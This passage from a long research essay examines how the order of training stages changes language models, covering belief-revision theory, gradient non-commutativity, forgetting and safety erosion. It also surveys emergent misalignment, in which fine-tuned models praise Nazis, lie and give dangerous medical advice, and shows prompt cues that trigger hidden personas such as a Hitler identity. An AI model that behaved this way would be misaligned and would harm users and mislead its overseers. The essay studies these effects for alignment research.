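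A lexicographic upgrade is the limit of a commuting rule but doesn't itself commute, because it has no fixed strength. Suppose a bonus of 10 for φ comes first and a bonus of 100 for ψ comes second. Detail-only responses then beat warning-only ones by 100 to 10, and they would still do so if the same two bonuses came in the opposite order. But a lexicographic upgrade has to outweigh every difference already in the ranking, including the one the previous upgrade made. Whichever upgrade comes second therefore needs the larger bonus, so swapping the upgrades also swaps their strengths.

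### Rates that the next stage disturbs

Now suppose the developer wants warnings in 90% of responses and detail in 20%, and imposes each rate by Jeffrey's rule. Initially, 40% of responses have both features, 10% have only a warning, 10% have only detail and 40% have neither, so detailed responses usually carry warnings.

| Step | Both | Warning only | Detail only | Neither | Warnings | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
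| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% |
| Set warnings to 90% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 90% | 74% |
| Then set detail to 20% | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 75% | 20% |
| Instead, set detail to 20% first | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 32% | 20% |
| Then set warnings to 90% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 46% |

In either order, the model meets the later target exactly but drifts away from the earlier one. Cutting detail also cuts warnings, because the two tend to occur together. Wagner reports in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that two such updates give the same result in either order if and only if neither changes the probabilities that the other sets. If all four groups had started at 0.25, the developer would have got 90% and 20% in either order.

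When two targets concern the same feature, the later one replaces the earlier. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) gives an example in which the second piece of uncertain evidence "overwrites" the first, and suggests incorporating both jointly. Khalifa and colleagues' method for controlling text applies target frequencies jointly in this way. Here, its target distribution would give the four groups probabilities of about 0.198, 0.702, 0.002 and 0.098. Alternating between the two Jeffrey updates many times leads to the same distribution, whichever update comes first.

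The order of examples within a single mixed dataset doesn't matter either, because the form of Jeffrey's rule that Jacobs uses averages over all of them. Order matters when a developer splits the data into stages and lets the model converge at the end of each one.

### Whether this is a defect

Some philosophers see the order-dependence as a reason to reject Jeffrey's rule, arguing that it shouldn't matter which of the same two experiences came first. Wagner replies that this objection combines two principles. He accepts the first, that the same learning should lead to the same final beliefs in either order. He calls the second, that the same learning should always appear in the rule as the same target probabilities, "profoundly mistaken".

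Rudolf Carnap had already pointed out to Jeffrey, in letters in the late 1950s, that a target probability reflects all the evidence so far, not only the latest experience. A glimpse that brings one person to 90% might bring another, who has just heard evidence on the other side, only to 60%. In his 2000 paper on the dispute, Marc Lange likewise asks what makes two sensory experiences the same. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) even presents the ranking-theory version of Jeffrey's rule under the heading "All Things Considered".

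Hartry Field worked out in 1978 how to separate the new learning from the old. His method uses the Bayes factor, which is the new odds divided by the old odds. If the cells of the partition are E₁ to E_n, Jeffrey's rule becomes

P_new(A) = Σ_i G_i P_old(A and E_i) / Σ_i G_i P_old(E_i)

where G_i is the geometric mean of the Bayes factors for E_i against each cell, including itself. Raising warnings from 50% to 90% takes the odds from 1 to 9, so the Bayes factor is 9. The two values of G are then 3 for "warning" and 1/3 for "no warning". A second update multiplies by its own numbers in the same way, so the updates commute if they keep those numbers when they change places.

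In the table, the Bayes factors change with the order of the lessons. With warnings first, they are 9 for warnings and about 1/11 for detail. With detail first, they are 1/4 for detail and about 19 for warnings. On Field's account, these are different lessons with the same targets. Learning the first pair of lessons in the opposite order would mean moving detail from 50% to 8% and then warnings from 25% to 75%. The result is again 75% warnings and 20% detail.

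Jeffrey hoped to use a simpler rule, multiplying each cell's probability by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Wagner shows that this can produce intermediate values that aren't valid probabilities. When the probability of a detailed response falls from 74% to 20%, the ratios are 0.27 for detailed responses and 3.08 for brief ones. Applied to starting probabilities of 50% each, they give 0.14 and 1.54, which add up to more than 1. Jeffrey later repaired the rule by dividing by the total, which amounts to using Bayes factors again. Wagner also reports that, if the partitions overlap enough, keeping the Bayes factors the same is necessary as well as sufficient for commutativity.

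In 1980 Daniel Garber objected that, on Field's account, repeating an experience would drive belief towards certainty. With a factor of 9, three identical glimpses would take a person from 50% to 90%, then 98.8%, then 99.9%, though the person learns hardly anything by looking again in the same bad light. Wagner thinks this objection led philosophers to neglect Field's result. Field took his numbers to be the direct effect of a physical stimulus, but the mathematics doesn't require this. One can instead say that the second glimpse contains almost no new information, so its factor is close to 1.

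In a related method, Judea Pearl's virtual evidence, the user states how much more probable the evidence would be under one hypothesis than under another, instead of setting a target. Such updates give the same result in either order. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) analyses and unifies the two methods. Dividing the target odds by the current odds turns a target into virtual evidence, and multiplying the result by the current odds recovers the target. The translation depends on the current probabilities, so it has to be redone after every update.

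The Bayes-factor reply seems right about beliefs, but it doesn't help a developer much. A developer's target is a command, not a summary of the evidence, so it is the same instruction even when imposed in a different order.

### Revising beliefs again and again

In 1997, Darwiche and Pearl argued that the standard postulates of belief revision allow improper responses to a series of observations, and they added four more (abstract on PhilArchive). *Darwiche & Pearl (1997): On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* explains that these limit how a plausibility ranking may change when someone learns φ. The order among φ-worlds must stay the same, and so must the order among ¬φ-worlds. A φ-world that was strictly more plausible than some ¬φ-world must remain so, and one that was at least as plausible must remain at least as plausible.

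Both the lexicographic upgrade and the milder policy meet all four conditions, and neither commutes, so the conditions don't require commutativity. They also allow a fault that seems worse. Suppose a model ranks responses, from best to worst, as "neither", "detail only", "warning only" and "both". Under the milder policy, promoting φ moves "warning only" to the top, and promoting ψ then moves "detail only" above it. The top response now lacks the warning, even though some responses satisfy both instructions. A lexicographic upgrade would have put the responses that satisfy both first. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) narrows the class of acceptable rules so that the second-to-last input always retains some influence.

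Another way to judge a rule is by whether it eventually finds the truth. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) describe a learner that receives an endless stream containing every true observation and no false ones. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always ranks the true possibility first.

One of their examples has three possibilities and two observations. Suppose that a programmer writes only Python, only JavaScript, or both, and the learner sees one program at a time. The learner has to start with "both" ranked last, because seeing only Python programs never counts against it. If the programmer does write both, then under the milder policy each Python program moves "only Python" to the top and each JavaScript program moves "only JavaScript" to the top, so the learner may switch between them forever.

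The lexicographic upgrade reaches the right answer, "both", after one program of each kind. If the order starts as JavaScript only, Python only, both, a Python program changes it to Python only, both, JavaScript only. A JavaScript program then moves "both" to the top, where it stays. Later programs can still swap the two options below it, so the full ranking continues to depend on the order of the data, but the learner's answer no longer changes.

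Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, prove that this holds much more widely. Conditioning and lexicographic revision can learn anything learnable from such streams, if the learner may start from an unusual ranking in which possibilities can get more plausible without end. The milder policy can't do this. An earlier version of the paper adds that if a stream contains finitely many errors, and later data correct each of them, only lexicographic revision still learns everything learnable. Conditioning fails because a single false observation can make it permanently delete the true possibility.

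Baccini and colleagues defend the milder policy in some settings. It succeeds whenever a finite set of observations is enough to single out each possibility and all possibilities start out ranked equally. It also succeeds with finitely many possibilities if the learner can receive negative observations, such as a report that the programmer doesn't know JavaScript, as well as positive ones.

Repeating the same true message can also fail to settle the listener's beliefs. In *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, Baltag and Smets (2011) note that this can happen with messages about the listener's own beliefs, but not with plain facts. They describe a pollster, Charles, who thinks Mary will most likely vote Democrat. He considers it less likely that she won't vote, and least likely that she will vote Republican, which is what she will in fact do. Suppose a source he barely trusts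 keeps telling him, "Either she votes Republican or you're wrong about whether she'll vote Democrat."

Charles believes she will vote Democrat, so the message is true if she votes Republican or stays at home. He finds staying at home more plausible, so the milder policy moves it to the top. Now he believes she won't vote Democrat, so the message is true if she votes Republican or Democrat. "Democrat" returns to the top, restoring his original belief. Every message was true, but he will never reach the truth this way. With lexicographic upgrades, he would believe "Republican" after the second message and keep believing it. Rewarding a model for departing from its most frequent current behavior might produce a similar cycle in training.

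### Evidence, target or command

Whether order should matter for a model depends on how each training stage acts on it. A developer can test how a stage acts by running it from two starting points. Suppose a stage that acts as evidence has a Bayes factor of 9 for warnings, and one that acts as a target has a target of 90%.

| The stage acts as | Result from 50% | Result from 10% | Result of a second run, after starting at 50% |
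|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| A target | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A command | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

Reinforcement learning that updates its reference should act like evidence at the optimum, so two stages should give the same result in either order. With a fixed original reference, it should act like a target and end at the same place from any starting point. Supervised fine-tuning also acts like a target if it runs until the model matches the data. If it stops early, it moves the model only part of the way to the target. Order matters much less for short stages, because halving two small gradient steps cuts the difference between the results of their two orders to about a quarter.

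If both stages act as evidence, swapping them should change nothing. If they act as targets, the rate set by the later stage should hold and the rate set by the earlier one should drift, but only if the two behaviours are correlated in the model. If they act as commands, order should matter on prompts where no response can obey both. A developer who swaps two stages and sees no difference should therefore test such prompts and check whether the behaviours were correlated before concluding that the training acts as evidence.

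## Does the order of training stages change a language model?

Gradient training, unlike Bayesian conditioning, isn't guaranteed to give the same result when the order of the stages changes. The second stage starts from the model the first stage produced, and the same data can push that model in a different direction than it would have pushed the original.

### Why two small steps don't commute

The losses L₁ and L₂ measure how badly a model with parameters θ does on tasks 1 and 2. The gradient g₁ lists how steeply L₁ rises as each parameter increases. A training step on task 1 subtracts ηg₁ from θ, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The Hessian matrix H₁ describes the curvature of L₁, which is how g₁ changes as the parameters change. The gradient g₂ and Hessian H₂ are the same quantities for L₂, and all four are evaluated at the starting parameters.

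A step on task 1 moves the parameters by −ηg₁. At the new point, the gradient for task 2 is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. A step on task 2 therefore ends at θ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁. The opposite order gives the same expression, except that the last term is η²H₁g₂. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ ≈ η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

with an error of order η³. The expression in brackets is a Lie bracket, a standard measure of how far two movements fail to commute. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, conjectured that it may be linked to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, checked the formula on small image classifiers. For small steps, the measured difference was 99% to 100% of the predicted one.

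The difference vanishes when H₂g₁ equals H₁g₂. This happens if the tasks depend on separate parameters, because moving along g₁ then has no effect on the gradient for task 2. It also happens if neither loss has curvature, because the gradients are then the same everywhere. Bayesian conditioning behaves like training without curvature, because a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds between two personas whatever the odds were before.

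Supervised training doesn't behave this way, even if it changes only the persona weights, because the gradient for each persona's score depends on the current weights. So an effect of order isn't by itself evidence against reweighting.

### From single steps to whole stages

A model with one parameter can show how the effect grows. Suppose stage A pulls the parameter θ towards +1 with loss ½(θ − 1)², and stage B pulls it towards −1 with loss ½(θ + 1)². The parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate η is 0.1, so each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the current stage's target.

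| Steps in each stage | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| 50 | −0.99 | 0.99 |

Training on both losses at once would leave the parameter at 0. With one step per stage, the effects of the stages almost add up, and the gap of 0.02 matches the formula. With 50 steps per stage, the last stage almost entirely determines the result. The same training rule can therefore look like accumulating evidence when the stages are short and like obeying the latest command when they are long.

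Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, tested how well the formula predicts which order of training on two datasets will give a language model the lower loss on a third. For supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time after one step on each dataset and 73.1% after 20. For direct preference optimisation, the figures were 98.9% and 72.2%.

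Those experiments trained only part of the model's final layer, using plain gradient descent. AdamW, a standard optimiser, also keeps running averages of past gradients, so it carries some history from one dataset to the next. With AdamW, the prediction was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps, not much better than chance. The formula explains why order matters, but developers can't yet use it to choose an order for a full training run.

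Kwapong's image classifiers show that stages can interfere even when their goals are compatible. In one set of tasks, a network learned to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3 and so on, using the same two outputs each time. It could have solved all of them by separating even digits from odd ones, but training on a new pair lowered accuracy on the old pair by 35 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points when each pair had its own outputs. Neither reweighting nor re-ranking predicts this kind of conflict, because it comes from the parameters the tasks share, not from what the tasks require.

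### Supervised fine-tuning before or after reinforcement learning

Developers usually put supervised fine-tuning first. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this order typically gives the best reported performance when a reliable reward model is available. *ACLArena* (2026) describes one practical reason: when a model was trained with reinforcement learning on search tasks without a supervised stage, it produced fewer validly formatted outputs and more truncated ones.

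Laboratories disagree, though, about how much supervised training to do before reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) notes that DeepSeek called an initial supervised stage necessary in its report on R1, while Meta warned in its report on Llama 4 that too much supervised training may constrain later reinforcement learning.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, ran both orders on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the scores on five sets of mathematics problems.

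| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.0 |
| Supervised only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, then supervised | 37.4 |

The last two rows differ, so the effects of the stages don't simply add up. The last stage doesn't fully determine the score either, because the bottom row is ten points below 47.3, the score for supervised training alone. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning is also lost. The earlier stage evidently made the later one less effective.

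Fu and colleagues trace this to entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model's outputs were nearly deterministic. Supervised training then raised entropy sharply while accuracy dropped, and entropy levelled off after about 90 steps. When supervised training started from the original model instead, entropy rose briefly and then kept falling. Adding a KL penalty to the supervised stage raised the final score only to 38.3.

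This result comes from one model and one subject, and a longer supervised stage might have recovered more of the lost performance. Still, the result is hard to explain by reweighting alone. Reweighting can account for a very confident model changing slowly at first, but not for the model getting worse at mathematics while training on correct demonstrations.

### Taking turns or training together

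A similar problem arises when a model is trained on demonstrations and preference comparisons one after the other. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that, for some datasets, the final model does worse on a weighted average of the two losses than the best model would, however long both stages run. This happens because each stage optimizes only its own loss. In their toy example, some parameter settings are good for both objectives, but sequential training moves past them on its way to the optimum of whichever objective comes last.

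Fernando and colleagues argue that a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model can't fully prevent this, because the preference data comes from a different distribution than the demonstrations. The penalty keeps the model close to the supervised one on the prompts in the preference data, but the demonstrations may cover quite different prompts.

Their simplest remedy chooses at random, before each step, whether to train on a demonstration or a comparison. In tests with Llama 3 8B, their joint methods beat sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by up to 31% in how often a judge model preferred the responses. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports similar forgetting and deals with it by adding the supervised loss to the preference loss. In mathematics, Fu and colleagues' own method, which combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning in a single stage,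 averaged 59.1, compared with 52.5 for the better of the two sequences. It also weights the two signals in a new way, so the gain isn't due only to training on both at once.

These results fit the view of training stages as targets, where imposing one target disturbs another and the remedy is to impose them jointly. But the disturbance is usually partial. *OrthAlign* (2025) trained models to be harmless and helpful in both orders:

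| Training | Harmless responses | Wins for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% |

The model does better on each quality when that quality is trained last, but the earlier stage keeps most of its effect. A lexicographic upgrade could produce this pattern if many prompts allow a response that is both harmless and helpful. However, the method restricts the second stage to directions that shouldn't interfere with the first, so ordinary training probably preserves less of the first stage's effect.

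Safety training seems especially vulnerable to later training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which a model lost more of its safety when it was trained on an ordinary task after safety training rather than before.

### Similar models with different histories

An earlier stage can also have effects that a test at the end of training misses. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave models the same web text and safety text late in pretraining, but in different orders. Later preference training made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the drop was smaller when the safety text had come last. On three sets of such requests, the average drop was 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points when the safety text had come last, and 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it had come first.

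*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that reached equal accuracy by different methods. These checkpoints responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning, even when their overall entropies overlapped. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a gentler form of supervised training left more entropy in the model. That model started reinforcement learning more slowly than one trained with the standard form, but ended with better results.

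These results don't refute reweighting, because accuracy and average entropy are crude summaries, and two models with the same accuracy can have quite different persona weights. They do suggest that a stage shouldn't be judged only by the scores it produces, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always reach the same endpoint from different starting points.

Models also carry an internal record of when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn. Each contained questions and answers about famous people, with their names replaced by random strings so that nothing from pretraining could reveal who was who. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations, to distinguish strings in the first dataset from strings in the last. The probes were right more than 90%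 of the time on strings they hadn't seen.

The record mostly reflects how recently the model trained on each dataset. When the model trained on one of the datasets again, that dataset moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. But the original order was still detectable after 30 further passes through all six datasets shuffled together, with the probes scoring about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. When the model trained on shuffled data from the beginning, the probes scored 50%. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that differences in loss or confidence didn't fully explain it.

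Neither a set of persona weights nor a preference order can represent a record of training order, because both describe only the model's current dispositions. The record may have little influence on ordinary behaviour, but after some extra fine-tuning the model was able to use it to report which stage a name came from with about 80% accuracy. A model could in principle learn to treat recent training differently from old training, which would matter to a developer trying to change its beliefs.

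### Fast suppression and slow drift

When a later stage removes a behaviour, the ability behind it may survive. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour and ability separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They used an artificial language whose sentences are generated from a tree with four levels of rules. In the main experiment, every symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, rather like synonyms. They pretrained a 12.6-million-parameter network on the whole language, then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of the six expansions.

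The other three soon fell from half of the network's output to nearly zero. But when one of them appeared in the context, the network still represented it almost the same way as its permitted synonyms, and predicted the rest of the sentence correctly. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it decayed.

The learning rate helps explain the gap. Luo and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which takes steps of roughly the learning rate, η, however large the gradient is. After t steps, a parameter has moved by about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only by about η√t if they point in random directions and partly cancel. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and to 1/η² for random drift. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates and found that the time to suppression scaled as 1/η and the time to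 lose representations scaled as 1/η². When they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very improbable, the representations still decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the parameters back towards their pretrained values could prevent the decay without affecting the suppression.

Reweighting fits the fast change, because the unwanted expansions lose probability while the network's way of handling them stays intact. A lexicographic upgrade also fits it. Neither fits the slow change, in which accumulated noise, rather than anything the data favours, damages the components themselves.

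Reweighting doesn't fully explain even the fast change. A simplified version of the network, limited to a fixed linear approximation around its pretrained state, suppressed the lowest-level rules on the same schedule as the real network but was slower on the higher levels, so some adjustment of the real network's features must have helped.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model of about 34 million parameters, pretrained on passages that switched at random between English and French. They then trained it on English alone. French nearly vanished from its output well before step 100, but its representations of French sentences began to degrade only after about step 100. When they reintroduced French at step 100, the model recovered it almost immediately. When they reintroduced it at step 1,000 or later, recovery took much longer. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and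 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained to use particular code formats, the same separation appeared only in some cases, so it is uncertain how widely the pattern holds in larger models.

### Does a fine-tuned model spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining distribution, which they call elasticity. In their theory, a language model is a program for compressing its training data, and training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Because the pretraining dataset is far larger than the fine-tuning dataset, the new training weakens the effects of fine-tuning far more than those of pretraining. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

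That argument does not depend on the order of the training stages. The theorem concerns a model trained on all the datasets together, and pretraining dominates because of its size, not because it came first.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints from a single run of supervised fine-tuning and trained each on responses from another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses always gave a lower loss than the reverse. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 when the second checkpoint was trained on the first one's responses and 0.202 when the first was trained on the second's. They conclude that undoing alignment is easier than doing it. But the loss might be lower only because the earlier checkpoint's responses were more predictable, and so easier for any model to fit.

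In another experiment, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B were fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models given the largest number of safe answers started out safest, but they lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than models given fewer. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. In tests on other models, the initial fall was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

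A faster fall is unsurprising if training moves a model towards a target. In the one-parameter example, a model that starts further from the target takes bigger steps towards it, but never overtakes one that started closer. Accumulating evidence can't explain the overtaking either, because extra safe examples should always leave the odds of a safe answer higher. If unsafe training were a lexicographic upgrade, the amount of earlier safe training would make no difference. So the reversal, if it holds up, is an effect of training history that none of these accounts predicts. It is weaker evidence for a pull towards pretraining, since the unsafe examples directly taught the opposite behaviour.

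*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that individual examples differ greatly in how much reversion they trigger, which a theory based only on dataset size can't capture. Moving back towards the original model doesn't always hurt performance. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning after supervised training brought the model's output probabilities closer to those of the starting model while its scores rose.

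### Training on John, then on Sam

A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post about the persona selection model proposed an experiment that could distinguish between some of these accounts. A developer first trains a model on documents about John, an AI assistant who likes the beach, football and Renaissance art. The developer then trains it on documents about Sam, who also likes the beach but prefers basketball and Dutch Golden Age painting, and finally gives it ordinary assistant training. Suppose this last stage teaches the model only to like the beach, and the developer then asks about its favourite sport.

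If the two characters start out equally probable and have equally many documents, the forecasts are:

| How training works | John, then Sam | Sam, then John |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian conditioning | Football and basketball equally often | The same |
| Lexicographic upgrades | Basketball | Football |
| Gradient descent, short stages | Nearly equal, with basketball slightly ahead | Nearly equal, with football slightly ahead |
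| Gradient descent, long stages | Almost always basketball | Almost always football |

The beach training doesn't change the balance between the characters under conditioning or upgrades, because both like the beach. Doubling the number of documents about John would also help to separate the accounts. This would favour football under conditioning, whatever the order of the training stages, but would change nothing under lexicographic upgrades, because repeating an upgrade has no effect.

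The developer could then return to John after different amounts of training on Sam. If the Sam stage had only suppressed John, a few documents about football should also bring back his taste for Renaissance art. If the stage had lasted long enough for the representation of John to decay, the model would have to relearn his tastes one by one. A preference order would be the same in both cases, with Sam above John.

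## Do models generalise from narrow data as a shift among personas would predict?

If fine-tuning moves a model towards a different kind of author, the model should pick up that author's other habits, including ones absent from the training data. Emergent misalignment is the best-known example. Later experiments changed the prompts, the mixture of data and the subject matter, and several help to distinguish reweighting personas from re-ranking outputs by the trained behaviour alone.

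### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on coding exercises. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that had security vulnerabilities the user never asked for and the assistant never mentioned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

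The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Neither of the two control datasets made the models broadly misaligned. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

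In the three-persona example, reweighting makes harmful wishes on unrelated topics more common as the malicious coder M gains weight. A lexicographic upgrade by φ ("writes insecure code unasked") instead ranks the careless coder C first, so harmful wishes disappear if the model answers only as its top-ranked persona. Even if M ranked first, the model would express harmful wishes at M's own rate, whatever the share of insecure code in the data.

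In real models, the rate of misaligned answers varies with the share of insecure code in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary assistant conversations, then asked the eight questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when a fifth of the data was insecure code and 43.3% when nine-tenths was. For GPT-4o, the figures were 22.3% and 25.0%. A ranking cannot produce this gradual change.

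The same experiment is hard to explain with the simplest version of reweighting, in which one set of persona weights applies to every prompt. M's extra weight would then show up with or without the formatting instruction, but without it GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The weights w(z | x) evidently depend heavily on whether the prompt resembles the bad examples.

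Emergent misalignment is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In the runs where it appeared, the models had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task, on average, at the last checkpoint before it became detectable. In the three-persona example, by contrast, insecure code and harmful wishes rise almost together.

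### Asking for the bad behaviour

The control in which the user asks for insecure code suggests a way to prevent the side effects of training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) added a line requesting the unwanted trait to each training prompt and removed it for testing. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

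The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow task. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Reweighting predicts the effect because the likelihoods depend on the prompt. Without the added line, one insecure sample multiplies the odds of M against the careful helper H by 80. If, when told to be malicious, H writes insecure code 60% of the time and M 90%, the same sample multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the prompt makes the response less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

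On this account, the meaning of the line should matter, and it does. A line that described a coding assistant without mentioning any fault had no protective effect, and neither did a meaningless string. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), report that prompts which bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly leave less of it after training. Tan and colleagues even taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" protected against Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did. (A similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.)

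For a re-ranking, the prediction depends on how the trained behaviour φ is described. If φ is "writes insecure code", the added line changes nothing and the model should end up just as misaligned. If φ is "writes insecure code unasked", the new data doesn't promote φ at all. The second description gives the right answer, but the logic provides no reason to choose it. Reweighting does provide a reason, because it compares how probable each persona made the response to that particular prompt.

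One of Tan and colleagues' three datasets contained nothing harmful, only an assistant expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model still became somewhat misaligned. Re-ranking by "has unpopular tastes" predicts only strange tastes. Reweighting can explain the result if writers who express such tastes are more often hostile or contrarian than average, though few people would have confidently predicted that.

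Some prompts can still bring out the unwanted behaviour in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" line gave misaligned answers when the prompt told them to be truth-seeking or honest. In another test, the training data consisted of biographical details that match Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. After training with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never gave that name, but the rate was close to 100% when the prompt included the line again. The rate was also substantial when the prompt said "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

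A careful reader would take that last instruction as a reason *not* to play Hitler. The shared wording seems to have acted as a cue regardless of its meaning. That is compatible with changing weights, but it is poor inference about who is speaking. The original control has a similar flaw. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt also mentioned preparing class materials, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. If the request had made all personas equally likely to comply, no prompt should have brought out extra malice.

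### Old names for birds

In another experiment, unrelated to harm, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to name bird species using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model took on a broad 19th-century persona, and Marks and colleagues mention that it gave the number of US states as 38. The country had 38 states between 1876 and 1889, decades after Audubon's book, so the model had generalised beyond the book to the 19th century more broadly.

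Reweighting favours the writers who use archaic bird names most consistently, who are mostly Victorians. Under a re-ranking by "uses archaic bird names", modern enthusiasts for old bird books would stay ahead of Victorians if they started out ahead, and the model would still say the US has 50 states.

The effect was much weaker in open models until Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a way to strengthen it. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an archaic bird name. After this training, only 8.1% of its answers to Michael's general questions showed a 19th-century persona. They then added 20,000 examples in which a user called James or Alice asks for a bird and gets a name still in use. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

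This is hard to explain with a fixed list of personas, because the extra examples are evidence for a modern author. Clarke and colleagues explain it with a regression model. When every example includes both Michael and a request for a bird, training can link the old-fashioned answers to the bird task, and they stay confined to that task. The contrasting examples rule out that link, so training links the answers to Michael instead.

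The same argument works in Bayesian terms. The hypothesis "this assistant always uses old names for birds" fits the first dataset but not the mixture, while "this assistant is Victorian when Michael is asking" fits both. Conditioning can therefore account for the result, but only if the hypotheses describe when a persona appears as well as what it is like. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas" for the same reason.

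### Persona features, vectors and an axis

If training shifts weight among existing characters, something inside the network should correspond to those characters and change during training. Wang and colleagues looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They tested 1,000 of the features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the network's activity and observing what the model writes.

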